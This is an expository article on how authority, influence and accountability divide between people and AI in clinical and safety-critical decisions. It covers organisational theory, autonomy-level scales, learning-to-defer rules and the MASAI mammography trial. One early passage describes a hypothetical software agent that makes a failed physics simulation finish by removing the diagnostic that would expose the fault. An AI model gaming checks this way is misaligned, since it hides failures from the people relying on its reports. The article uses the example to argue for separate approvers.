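# Who Decides When People and AI Share a Decision: Authority, Influence and Accountability in Clinical and Safety-Critical Use

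## What it means to hold a decision

Hospitals, banks, airlines and software firms now make many consequential decisions using both a person and a computer system. Software screens patients on a ward for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a doctor orders the treatment. An underwriting program turns down a loan application, and a bank clerk tells the customer. The question of whether the human or the AI decides rarely has a single answer, because a decision consists of several steps, and the right to take a step, the practical power over it and the duty to answer for it may belong to different parties.

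Little research examines who holds the authority to decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and workplace design and found only 14 that dealt with the question directly. Most of the useful vocabulary comes from older work on companies and governments.

### The steps of a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) divided the decision process into four steps: initiation (proposing a course of action), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (checking how the deciders performed and rewarding them accordingly). In a hospital, a junior doctor may propose a drug, a consultant approve it, a nurse give it and a pharmacist review the prescriptions at the end of the month.

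Fama and Jensen argued that large companies survive, even though their managers spend other people's money, because they have different people approve and monitor projects from those who start and carry them out. This separation matters because the managers who run the projects do not bear most of the financial result. A small family firm can do without it, since the owner knows the business and loses her own money when she gets it wrong. In a large organisation, many people each hold a piece of the relevant knowledge, which is hard to pass on. That is a reason to let these people make the proposals and have somebody else check them.

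An AI system bears even less of the consequences of a decision than a salaried manager does. As DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, it has no career or professional standing to lose, and the threat of prison cannot deter it. DeBardeleben concludes, much as Fama and Jensen do, that the process that proposes an action should not also be its sole approver and auditor. The parallel is imperfect, because managers go wrong when they pursue their own interests, whereas DeBardeleben's main example is a software agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the run to finish by removing the diagnostic that would have revealed the fault. A separate approver helps in both cases, provided the approver can recognise what has gone wrong.

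At the companies that build AI, whether people are in charge now depends on which step of a decision is meant. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published. At Anthropic, AI agents write more than 90% of the code that goes into the company's codebase. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. Senior staff still approve the most consequential actions, such as releasing a model. AI is also doing more of the proposing. The share of research and development work that Anthropic describes its model Claude as leading rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

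### The right to decide and the power to decide

When people speak of the final say, they usually mean approval. But the person who approves a decision may have a great deal of control over it or almost none. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) gave economists the standard terms for distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what gets decided.

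Suppose the director of a clinic has to sign every equipment purchase, and for years she has signed whatever the clinic's engineer proposed. She is free to refuse, but she cannot tell a good infusion pump from a bad one and would probably do worse if she picked a different model herself. The director has formal authority over the purchase, and the engineer has real authority. Later, the engineer proposes new accounting software. The director used to be an accountant and knows the products, so she picks a different one. She has both formal and real authority over that purchase.

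The two purchases differ in information. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their aims do not conflict too badly. Signing without checking can therefore be sensible. The risk is that the engineer may favour the pump that is easiest to maintain over the one that best suits the patients, and the director would never find out. Their mathematical model is chiefly about how the final say affects each side's effort, but two of its results are also relevant to any busy ward. A superior with too many matters to check loses effective control over them and endorses poor proposals. And the more urgent the decision, the more likely she is to approve it after a cursory look.

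Real authority is hard to observe. A boss who deliberately stays out of small matters but watches large ones closely leaves much the same record of approvals as a boss who understands neither. Counting how often a boss overrules people does not settle which kind she is, because subordinates stop proposing what they expect her to reject. Aghion and Tirole raise this difficulty themselves.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, argues that a system can gain real authority by setting out the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, a doctor who picks from three treatments on a screen may never have considered a fourth that the system left out.

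Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, describes a slower route to the same problem. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves the recommendation. Nobody has made an obvious mistake, but the briefing no longer includes the assumptions and doubts in the original, so the executive commits the organisation on grounds she can no longer inspect. Hill calls this loss "qualification attrition". The proposal is theoretical and has no data behind it so far. If it is right, nobody in particular may hold real authority in a long chain, a possibility that a model of one boss and one subordinate leaves out.

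### Answering for the result

In ordinary speech, "accountability" has a looser meaning than either kind of authority. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined it narrowly enough to check whether it exists in a given case. He described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever has standing to judge the actor, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

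The word "may" in Bovens's definition means that consequences must be possible but need not be imposed. They can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a damaged reputation. A hospital that publishes its error rates is transparent, but by this definition it is accountable only if a particular body can question it about them and it could face consequences. Control is broader than accountability, because an order given in advance controls what people do without obliging anyone to explain themselves.

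In large organisations, so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot work out who should answer for it. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all the others, or each individual for his or her own part. Medical disciplinary tribunals take the last approach and try to establish how far a particular physician met professional standards.

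An AI system can add to the chain of participants in a decision, but no tribunal can summon it. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same definition to AI and has the forum question a responsible party, such as the developer. Kun insists that there is no accountability without a sanction, and adds a final stage in which the judgement leads to changes in the system, since the purpose is to improve future conduct. DeBardeleben would call such a change engineering feedback, because it alters the machine afterwards but fear of it did not restrain the machine beforehand. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because in both views people and institutions are ultimately the ones who answer.

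Carrying out a task, having authority over it and answering for it are separate matters, although job descriptions tend to bundle them. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) kept the three apart in *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of 28 reports. One report covered a voice program that made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients who were due for a procedure. The program gave approved instructions, collected answers and routed concerns to nurses. It was not allowed to give medication advice, and a registered nurse had to review and attest every encounter. In a study of patients with balance disorders, nurses instead carried out what software proposed, asking patients the questions it generated and entering the answers. Specialists who did not see the program's output made the diagnosis.

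El Arab and colleagues caution that having a nurse at the end of a workflow does not show that the review was informed, timely or able to stop anything. They also looked for studies that had tested accountability, or redress for patients, after an AI-related error, and found none.

### When the person who answers did not decide

The best available description of how this feels to the people involved comes from *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 workers in the United States. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings, ranging from restaurant-style crew members to a recruiting director. Each had used a workplace AI system for at least three months. The interviews lasted about an hour and a half and included a demonstration of the system. Lee and colleagues used them to identify three roles that AI can occupy.

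The AI is an *assistant* when it supports a worker who makes the decision and is responsible for the outcome. The six physicians described their diagnostic and decision-support tools this way. One radiologist said that "the human is still the gold standard". He wanted a warning when a scan fell outside the conditions in which the software performs well.

When the AI is an *arbiter*, it makes the decision and the worker explains it. Automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff dealt with the applicants. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed a medical-insurance problem or a natural disaster. The managers judged from experience that the refusals left out relevant context, but they had little way to add it or change the result.

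As a *manager*, the AI directs the work, or makes recommendations that become the expected course. Software assigned crew members their shifts and stations, and someone checked that they complied. The recruiting director could in principle reject the system's recommendation, but reported that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". An AI that puts a recommendation on a screen can thus be acting as either an assistant or a manager. Lee and colleagues sorted the cases by what the workplace expected. In the hospitals, questioning the output was part of the job, while in the management settings people were expected to justify departing from it.

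Lee and colleagues call this problem *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority over those outcomes has shifted to the AI. This covers two different situations. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the recruiting director kept formal authority but lost some real authority, while the bankers had neither, at least over the loan. It is debatable whether the bankers are accountable in Bovens's narrow sense, which involves actors explaining their own conduct, because they were explaining the bank's. Lee and colleagues use "accountable" more broadly, to include anyone who has to absorb the consequences, such as a banker facing an angry customer.

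Sixteen interviews can show that such arrangements exist and how people experience them, but not how common they are. A bigger problem, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that each role corresponds mainly to one domain, with the assistants in healthcare and the arbiters in finance. The data therefore can't show whether the bankers' frustrations come from the arrangement or from banking. The study also left out the executives who chose the systems, the designers who built them, and the customers and patients affected by them. A second coder labelled a subset of the interview material and agreed closely with the first (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but that check covered only the labels for individual passages, and the three roles are the team's interpretation. A radiologist who reports making the final call is describing formal authority, and it would take an experiment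 to find out how much the software's marks influence his reading.

### One alert under three arrangements

A sepsis alert at Penn State Hershey Medical Center illustrates the distinctions. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* describes software that continuously screens adult patients against a set of criteria. When a clinician opens the chart of a patient who meets them, an alert appears and shows which criteria triggered it. The clinician can continue to the chart without acting, open an "advisor" and sign orders there, or record why the patient does not need treatment, for instance because the cause is probably not an infection.

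Suppose an AI advises a doctor by sending an alert with a ready-made order for blood tests and a first dose of antibiotics. Nothing happens until the doctor signs, so she holds formal authority over the case. She also holds real authority if she has examined the patient and can judge whether the alert makes sense. Near the end of a night shift, after a dozen alerts, she may sign only because she has no better information than the software has. Real authority has then passed to the software, although the record looks the same. Either way, the doctor answers to her superiors and possibly to a disciplinary tribunal, as she would if she ignored the alert.

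Now suppose the hospital changes its policy so that the AI's order goes through after ten minutes unless the doctor cancels it. Formal authority is now split, because the policy gives the software the right to start treatment and leaves the doctor a veto. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar arrangement, called "contingent delegation", in which a subordinate needs no prior approval and the superior can intervene afterwards, but with some burden. The superior will then intervene only when the harm she discovers is worse than that burden. On the ward, the burden is an interruption and perhaps a written justification, and a veto cannot undo a drug that a nurse has already given. In practice, the doctor controls only the cases she gets to in time, and the software controls the rest. The hospital answers for the policy. The doctor answers for not cancelling, which is reasonable only so far as she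 had the time and information to do it.

In the final case, the AI acts alone. It sends the order at once, and the doctor learns of it from the chart. The software now has both formal and real authority over the individual case, within limits set by the people who chose its threshold and wrote the order. The hospital keeps formal authority over the rule, since it can change the threshold or withdraw the permission. The software cannot be held accountable, so the hospital has to be, perhaps along with the manufacturer. But if the records still name the ward doctor as the responsible prescriber, she is in the bankers' position and has to explain to a family a treatment that she neither chose nor could have stopped.

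Engineers have devised much finer scales of machine autonomy than these three settings, but a ward has to decide the same things whichever scale it uses. *From microscopy to antimicrobial decisions*, a guide to infectious disease in critical care, recommends deciding them before the software goes live. It says each deployment should have a named owner and a backup, and the team should define who receives the results, who can override them and how staff document disagreements. For the alert that acts alone, the team could not truthfully list the ward doctor as able to override it, and the named owner would have to be someone with the power to change the rule.

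## Scales that grade how much authority a machine has

The best known of the finer scales dates from 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank were studying undersea teleoperation, in which people on the surface control a machine far below. They listed ten ways of dividing the work between an operator and a computer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of software agents, starts its history of autonomy levels with theirs. Sheridan restated the list in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens, roughly as follows:

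1. The computer offers no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
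9. It acts, and determines for itself whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

The sepsis alert that waits for the doctor's signature is at level 5, the version that acts unless she vetoes it within ten minutes is at level 6, and the version that acts alone is at level 7 or 8. The steps are uneven because moving from 5 to 6 makes the doctor's silence count as consent, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what she is told afterwards.

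Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens thought a single number was too crude, because the ten levels mainly describe choosing and acting. They divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A bedside system might collect every vital sign and calculate a risk score unaided, suggest one treatment, and leave the doctor to order it. Automation would be high in the first two stages, moderate in the third and absent from the fourth. Separating the stages helps show where software has real authority even though it has no right to choose.

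### A scale for clinical work

Liu and Liu (2026) proposed a five-level scale for medicine in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* published the paper on 24 November, so other researchers have had little time to test the scale. The table below applies it to a patient with worsening kidneys who takes a drug that the kidneys clear, so the usual dose may now be too high. The level names are Liu and Liu's, and the dosing examples are illustrations.

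| Level | Name | What the software would do about the dose |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the latest kidney results beside the current dose |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend a lower dose, which the doctor orders herself |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fill in the order for a lower dose and hold it until the doctor approves |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Send the order without asking, within the hospital's limits |
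| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Keep adjusting the dose for weeks and revise the plan as results arrive |

The level depends only on whether the software has authority to carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it in the particular case.

Liu and Liu call the line between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, because above it the software prepares something that a computer can execute. At A1, the doctor has to enter the drug and the dose herself, and she may notice a problem while doing it. At A2, one click may be enough, but it has to amount to "explicit, informed, case-specific authorization" and come before the order goes out.

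The line between A2 and A3 is the delegation boundary. Above it, the software can act without anyone approving the particular case at the time. A department head who signs a dosing protocol in January has not approved what the software does to a patient in March. On a plain reading, a doctor who fails to cancel an order within ten minutes has not approved it either, so levels 6 and 7 of the older scale both fall under A3. Grouping them loses some detail, because level 6 gives the doctor time to stop some mistakes and level 7 does not. But the boundary is widely shared. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, also treats drafting a set of orders for approval and placing an order autonomously as different levels of agency.

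A draft Utah law, posted the day Liu and Liu's paper came out, divides systems at nearly the same point. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to take it. This category covers A0 to A2, so the draft doesn't distinguish advice from a ready-made order. A "directive" system acts before a provider reviews the case, under an approved written protocol, which is close to A3. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft has no bill number yet, and the state is still asking for comments.

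Liu and Liu grade one task and one action at a time, in the workflow where the hospital uses them. This suits hospital software, which tends to do several things at once. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for clinical leaders, describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that can query clinical data and pre-fill sets of orders. Retrieving the data would be A0, and preparing the orders would be A2 as long as a doctor has to approve them. The guide also mentions inbox tools that sort patients' messages, draft replies and, in some configurations, send them. Switching on sending moves the reply from A2 to A3 even though the same model writes it, so a hospital that graded the product only at purchase would miss the change.

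The hospital then has to record what it has permitted. Liu and Liu use an "automation scope of practice", modelled on the document that sets out what a nurse or pharmacist may do. It lists what the software may do and under what conditions. When those conditions fail, the hospital withholds, downgrades or suspends the action. For example, if the dosing software has no recent kidney result, it could lose its permission to send orders and go back to drafting them. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* suggests how to fill in such a record. The hospital splits the workflow into tasks and rates each by its clinical risk, how easily someone can verify the output, how urgent it is and how much it depends on a physician's judgement. It then checks for reasons to require closer review, such as irreversible harm, before deciding who may act on the output and who must supervise.

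Grading each action separately works less well when actions build on one another. Suppose an agent lowers a heart patient's diuretic on Monday, moves her blood test to the following week because she seems stable, and then postpones her appointment until the test is back. Each step might be reasonable and within the agent's limits, but together they leave her on a new dose with nobody checking on her. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* argues that defensible actions can use up the options for correcting a mistake before any harm is visible. It proposes tracking outstanding obligations and reducing the agent's authority while clinicians can still put things right. Nobody has shown that this would be safer than existing safeguards. Liu and Liu partly allow for the problem by recording a system's "temporal reach" alongside its level, but recording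 duration does not capture the combined effects of several actions.

Their scale also lacks basic evidence that two people grading the same system would give it the same level. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of this, and they say their own examples illustrate the reasoning but do not show that it is reliable. They do not treat A4 as a goal, and they think A1 or A2 may remain the right setting for many tasks.

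### Levels for aircraft and software agents

EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, set out three main levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI. At Level 1, the system may improve the user's perception (1A) or help her choose what to do (1B), but she makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions, and the user can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, either under remote human monitoring (3A) or with no human involvement (3B). The scheme draws on the four stages. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* matches gathering and analysing information to Level 1, and deciding and acting to Levels 2 and 3.

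EASA also ties its levels to accountability. Throughout Level 2, the user stays accountable for the operation, including actions the system selected. For Level 3, the agency accepted that transferring authority would affect who is accountable for the result, and left that question to later guidance.

EASA released a draft of that guidance in 2026 as a proposed Issue 03, which extends to Level 3, and took comments until 12 August. It was still listed as "proposed" on the agency's website in December. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft, it adds a Level 0 for software that analyses information in the background without interacting with a user. It also raises the possibility of "delegated oversight" at Level 3, where an independent system replaces the human supervisor. The concept paper is not binding. EASA is writing the rules separately, and Bailey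 (2026), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that the first proposal prepares for AI-based assistance (Level 1) and AI-human teaming (Level 2).

Software agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, have a scale built around the user. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They illustrate their five levels with a single request, for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

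- **L1, user as operator.** The user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked.
- **L2, user as collaborator.** Both edit the plan and divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work at any point.
- **L3, user as consultant.** The agent leads and asks for the user's views. She can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
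- **L4, user as approver.** The agent comes to her only when it needs something, such as a password or her agreement to a consequential action.
- **L5, user as observer.** She can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The five levels are still current, and the TrustX framework adopted them in July 2026. Feng and colleagues kept the model, its tools and the request the same at every level to show that autonomy is a design decision and does not follow automatically from capability. A powerful agent can work at L1 if its developer makes it wait for the user, and a weak one can do a simple job unsupervised.

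*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) describes an engineering system that could technically take actions but whose deployers let it only answer questions and recommend findings. Engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down a well, and nobody can check the system's outputs against an independent source of truth. The paper reasons that, with these limits on the system, a mistake will reach a human reviewer as a bad recommendation, which she can catch. This is sensible for irreversible actions, but the lack of an independent check also makes the reviewer's job harder, so catching mistakes depends mostly on her expertise.

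### One medication order on four scales

One example is a tool that reads a patient's chart, drafts a medication order and holds it until the doctor signs. The table grades this tool and three variants by each scale's definitions. EASA wrote its levels for aviation, so applying them to a hospital ward is only a comparison.

| What the tool does | Ten levels | Clinical scale | EASA | Feng and colleagues |
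|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a drug; the doctor writes the order | 4 | A1 | 1B | L1 |
| Drafts the order; the doctor signs | 5 | A2 | 1B or 2 | L1 or L4 |
| Sends the order unless the doctor cancels within ten minutes | 6 | A3 | 2, while she can still cancel | No clear place |
| Sends the order at once and informs the doctor | 7 | A3 | 2 or 3, depending on her power to override | L5 |

The drafting tool is clearly A2. Its level on EASA's scale depends on whether transmitting a signed order counts as the doctor's action or the software's. The tool only assists if the action is the doctor's, but it is Level 2 if the action is the software's. The general definitions could support either reading.

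The disagreement with Feng and colleagues goes deeper, because their user-role scale could place the same drafting tool at L1 or L4. L1 includes agents that suggest an action and wait for approval, while L4 includes agents that do nearly all the work and return for a sign-off. If the doctor has examined the patient, chosen a drug and asked the tool to fill in the form, she is an operator (L1). If the tool has searched the chart, compared the drugs and picked one before she looks at the case, she is an approver (L4). Both arrangements are A2, because the software cannot act until she signs. The user-role scale therefore reflects a difference in real authority that the clinical level leaves out. However, it has no obvious place for a timed veto, which matters a good deal on a ward.

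The labels can mislead because their meanings differ between scales. In Liu and Liu's scale, A2 means that a person confirms each action, while in *Separating Capability from Permission* it means that the system takes no actions. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which classifies 8,532 registered studies, uses A2 for a category it equates with high-risk autonomous devices. "Consultant" also has more than one meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents Feng's roles, in which the human is the consultant and the agent leads, alongside an earlier scale in which the consultant is an AI that contributes only when a person calls on it. A contract for "A2" or "consultant-level" software therefore needs to name the scale.

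### When advice settles the case

All these scales mainly record what a system may do, but a system with no right to act can still determine most decisions. For example, a hospital might have an A1 tool that recommends whether to admit emergency patients and an A3 tool that reschedules routine blood tests without anyone's approval. If doctors follow the A1 tool's recommendations 98 times in 100, it may affect patients far more than the A3 tool, even though it ranks lower.

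The 98% does not prove that the recommendations changed the doctors' decisions, since the doctors might have made the same choices alone. But even if an experiment showed that the recommendations often changed their minds, the level would still be A1. This is a problem for anyone who uses levels as a safeguard. For instance, Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, would restrict AI to a supporting role in high-risk work and leave the final decision to people. They also say that human choices must truly shape the outcome, but a supporting role cannot guarantee that.

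Approval has the same weakness further up the scale. Feng and colleagues observe that an L4 agent that can do something dangerous after one simple approval poses much the same risk as an L5 agent that needs none. El Arab and colleagues' caution about nurses' sign-offs also applies here, and they add that a reviewer needs competence, independence and a view of what the system is doing. Liu and Liu partly address this by requiring that authorisation at A2 be informed. Read literally, that requirement means a tool no longer meets the definition of A2 if doctors sign its orders unread, even if its settings have not changed. To grade the tool, a hospital would therefore have to observe how doctors use it as well as read its manual.

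Liu and Liu answer the larger objection by describing decision influence separately from the level. The admissions tool would be A1 with high influence, and the scheduling tool A3 with low influence. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of clinical robots, similarly recommends reporting four things side by side: what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets the goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable.

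Keeping influence out of the level is reasonable because a hospital sets permissions and can check them before the software goes live, whereas influence varies with the ward, the hour and the experience of the staff. If influence counted towards the level, the same tool might be A1 on a quiet morning and higher that night. However, people can easily quote the level and leave out the description. A committee that sees only "A1" on a summary sheet may approve the admissions tool with little scrutiny and spend its time on the blood tests. The separate description helps only if somebody measures the influence and the hospital's rules take the result into account, for instance by requiring closer monitoring of any tool that often changes doctors' decisions, whatever its level.

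## Dividing cases between the machine and the person

A level of autonomy describes what a tool may do with any case it handles. A clinic can also divide authority by case, so that software settles some requests alone and a person settles the others. Suppose a clinic receives a hundred requests a day to renew prescriptions. Its software might approve eighty and pass the other twenty to a doctor. Researchers call it deferral when one party passes a case to the other under a set rule. The rule can matter more than the doctor's right to refuse a renewal, because she never sees the eighty that the software approves.

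### The basic rule

Most deferral rules compare costs. Software and doctors both make mistakes, and a doctor's time costs money as well. The machine should therefore decide a case when

*expected cost of the machine's errors ≤ expected cost of the person's errors + cost of the person's time*

and should otherwise pass it on. The expected cost of errors is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm a mistake would do. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) prices an expert in the same way, as the loss from the expert's prediction plus a known consultation fee.

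The table applies the rule to two patients who want a prescription renewed, using invented numbers. One is a man who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years. The other is a woman with failing kidneys who has just started a heart drug. A doctor's review costs $15.

| | Man on a stable dose | Woman with failing kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the software is wrong | 1% | 6% |
| Chance that the doctor is wrong | 0.8% | 2% |
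| Harm from a mistake | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Software's expected cost | $10 | $300 |
| Doctor's expected cost, with her time | $8 + $15 = $23 | $100 + $15 = $115 |
| Who decides | Software | Doctor |

The software gets the man's request even though the doctor is slightly more accurate, because her extra accuracy is worth $2 and her time costs $15. When a mistake does the same harm whoever makes it, the case goes to the doctor if her accuracy advantage exceeds the cost of her time divided by the harm. For the man, that threshold is $15/$1,000, or 1.5 percentage points, and her advantage is only 0.2 points.

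Suppose the clinic decides that it has undervalued the harm, since a wrong renewal could lead to a stroke, and raises the figure to $20,000. The threshold falls to 0.075 points, and the man's request now goes to the doctor. This happens only because someone changed a number in the settings, with no change in the man's health, the software or the doctor.

Whoever sets the price of a doctor's time holds a decision right over every case the machine decides. A manager who raises that price keeps some cases from reaching a doctor, even though she never opens a patient's chart. She also has an interest in where the price is set, because the clinic pays for the doctor's time while the patient suffers most of the harm from a mistake. A clinic that counted only its own costs would therefore send fewer cases to a doctor than its patients would want.

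### Learning the rule from past decisions

Nobody knows the true chance of error for a particular patient, so the clinic has to estimate it. The simplest method is to have the software send the doctor any case in which its confidence is low. But this ignores how well the doctor would do. If a scan is so blurred that she would be guessing too, sending it to her wastes her time. And the software may keep a case because it is fairly confident, even though she would almost never get that case wrong.

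"Learning to defer" takes the person's record into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the idea to work by Madras and colleagues. In Mozannar and Sontag's version, set out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a computer learns two functions together: a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that chooses whether the classifier or the expert should give it. The training data are past cases, each with the information available at the time, the correct answer and the expert's decision. The system's score on each case depends on whether the rejector's choice, classifier or expert, got the answer right. The classifier can therefore neglect the cases that the expert handles well and concentrate on the rest.

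Standard training methods cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly, because the count jumps whenever a case changes hands. Mozannar and Sontag use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, which treats "defer" as one more possible answer alongside the diagnoses. In its basic form, the penalty for each case is

*−log p(correct answer) − e × log p(defer)*

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each option, and *e* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. A case that the expert got right pulls the model towards deferring on similar cases, while a case that the expert got wrong has no such pull. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising this penalty leads to the best possible division of cases. Without a charge for the expert's time, the system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's own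 best answer.

Real models are less flexible than the proof assumes. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) reports that Mozannar and colleagues later found such penalties can miss a simple classifier and rejector that together make no errors. Newer penalties fix this. Researchers have also extended the method to several experts, and in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) each expert has a separate cost. A hospital could use that version to choose among a nurse, a general practitioner and a specialist.

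A harder problem for a hospital is that the standard theory assumes the expert doesn't change. The doctors in the training records may have left. Those who remain now see only difficult cases instead of a mixture, which may make them slower or more tired. Once the software handles the easy cases alone, the hospital also stops learning how doctors would have handled them. It can recover some of that evidence by sending doctors a random sample of the easy cases, but this takes up some of the time it had hoped to save.

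Dividing cases has less support from clinical evidence than from mathematics. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and classed only 20 as screening or triage, where dividing cases is most natural. Most of the 140 measured short-term performance on a task and did not follow what happened to patients, but a large Swedish trial did.

### One radiologist or two

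In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Most women screened do not have cancer, so the second reading usually adds nothing. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that needed a second reading.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that a commercial program scored each scan in the AI group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial's lead researcher works.

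A radiologist read every scan, and people decided which women to call back for further tests. The program allocated the radiologists' attention but did not make the diagnosis. It came closest to doing so for women with the highest 1% of scores, because the trial's registered plan had radiologists recall them by default unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In 2025, Hernström and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026), added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

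| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

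The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The saving in labour is beyond doubt, and the extra cancers are unlikely to be due to chance. The result for interval cancers is weaker than many headlines suggested. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show a reduction. It did show what it was designed to show, that the rate would not be more than 20% higher. Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, describes the numbers of interval cancers as "comparable", which is fairer than AusDoc's headline.

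AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and 27% fewer of the "non-luminal A" subtypes (43 against 59), which tend to be more aggressive. These differences are encouraging but come from small numbers.

The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer cancers in the following two years. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, that reduction should have been much larger. Some of the 76 may be slow-growing cancers that would have appeared after the two years, and finding those early could help. Others might never have caused symptoms, and treating those does harm. Later screening rounds should help to tell the two kinds apart.

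The MASAI trial also cannot separate the effect of dividing up the scans from the effect of the AI's marks on them, because the women in the AI group got both. The clinical reference service epocrates describes the method as "AI-enabled single reading", but that leaves out the second radiologist, who reads the scans most likely to show cancer. A screening service that dropped the second reader altogether would be using a method that MASAI did not test.

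The trial's researchers set the threshold for a second reader between scores of 9 and 10. The program's manufacturer also influenced which women got one, since its software determines which scans score a 10. If an update made that score rarer, fewer women would get a second reader even though the hospital's written rule had not changed. The radiologist at the workstation controls neither the threshold nor the score, but she still decides whether to call a woman back and can do so even when the score is 2.

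### Screening eyes without an eye doctor

In other systems, nobody reviews the cases below the threshold. IDx-DR, for example, screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in April 2018 to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, later renamed it LumineticsCore.

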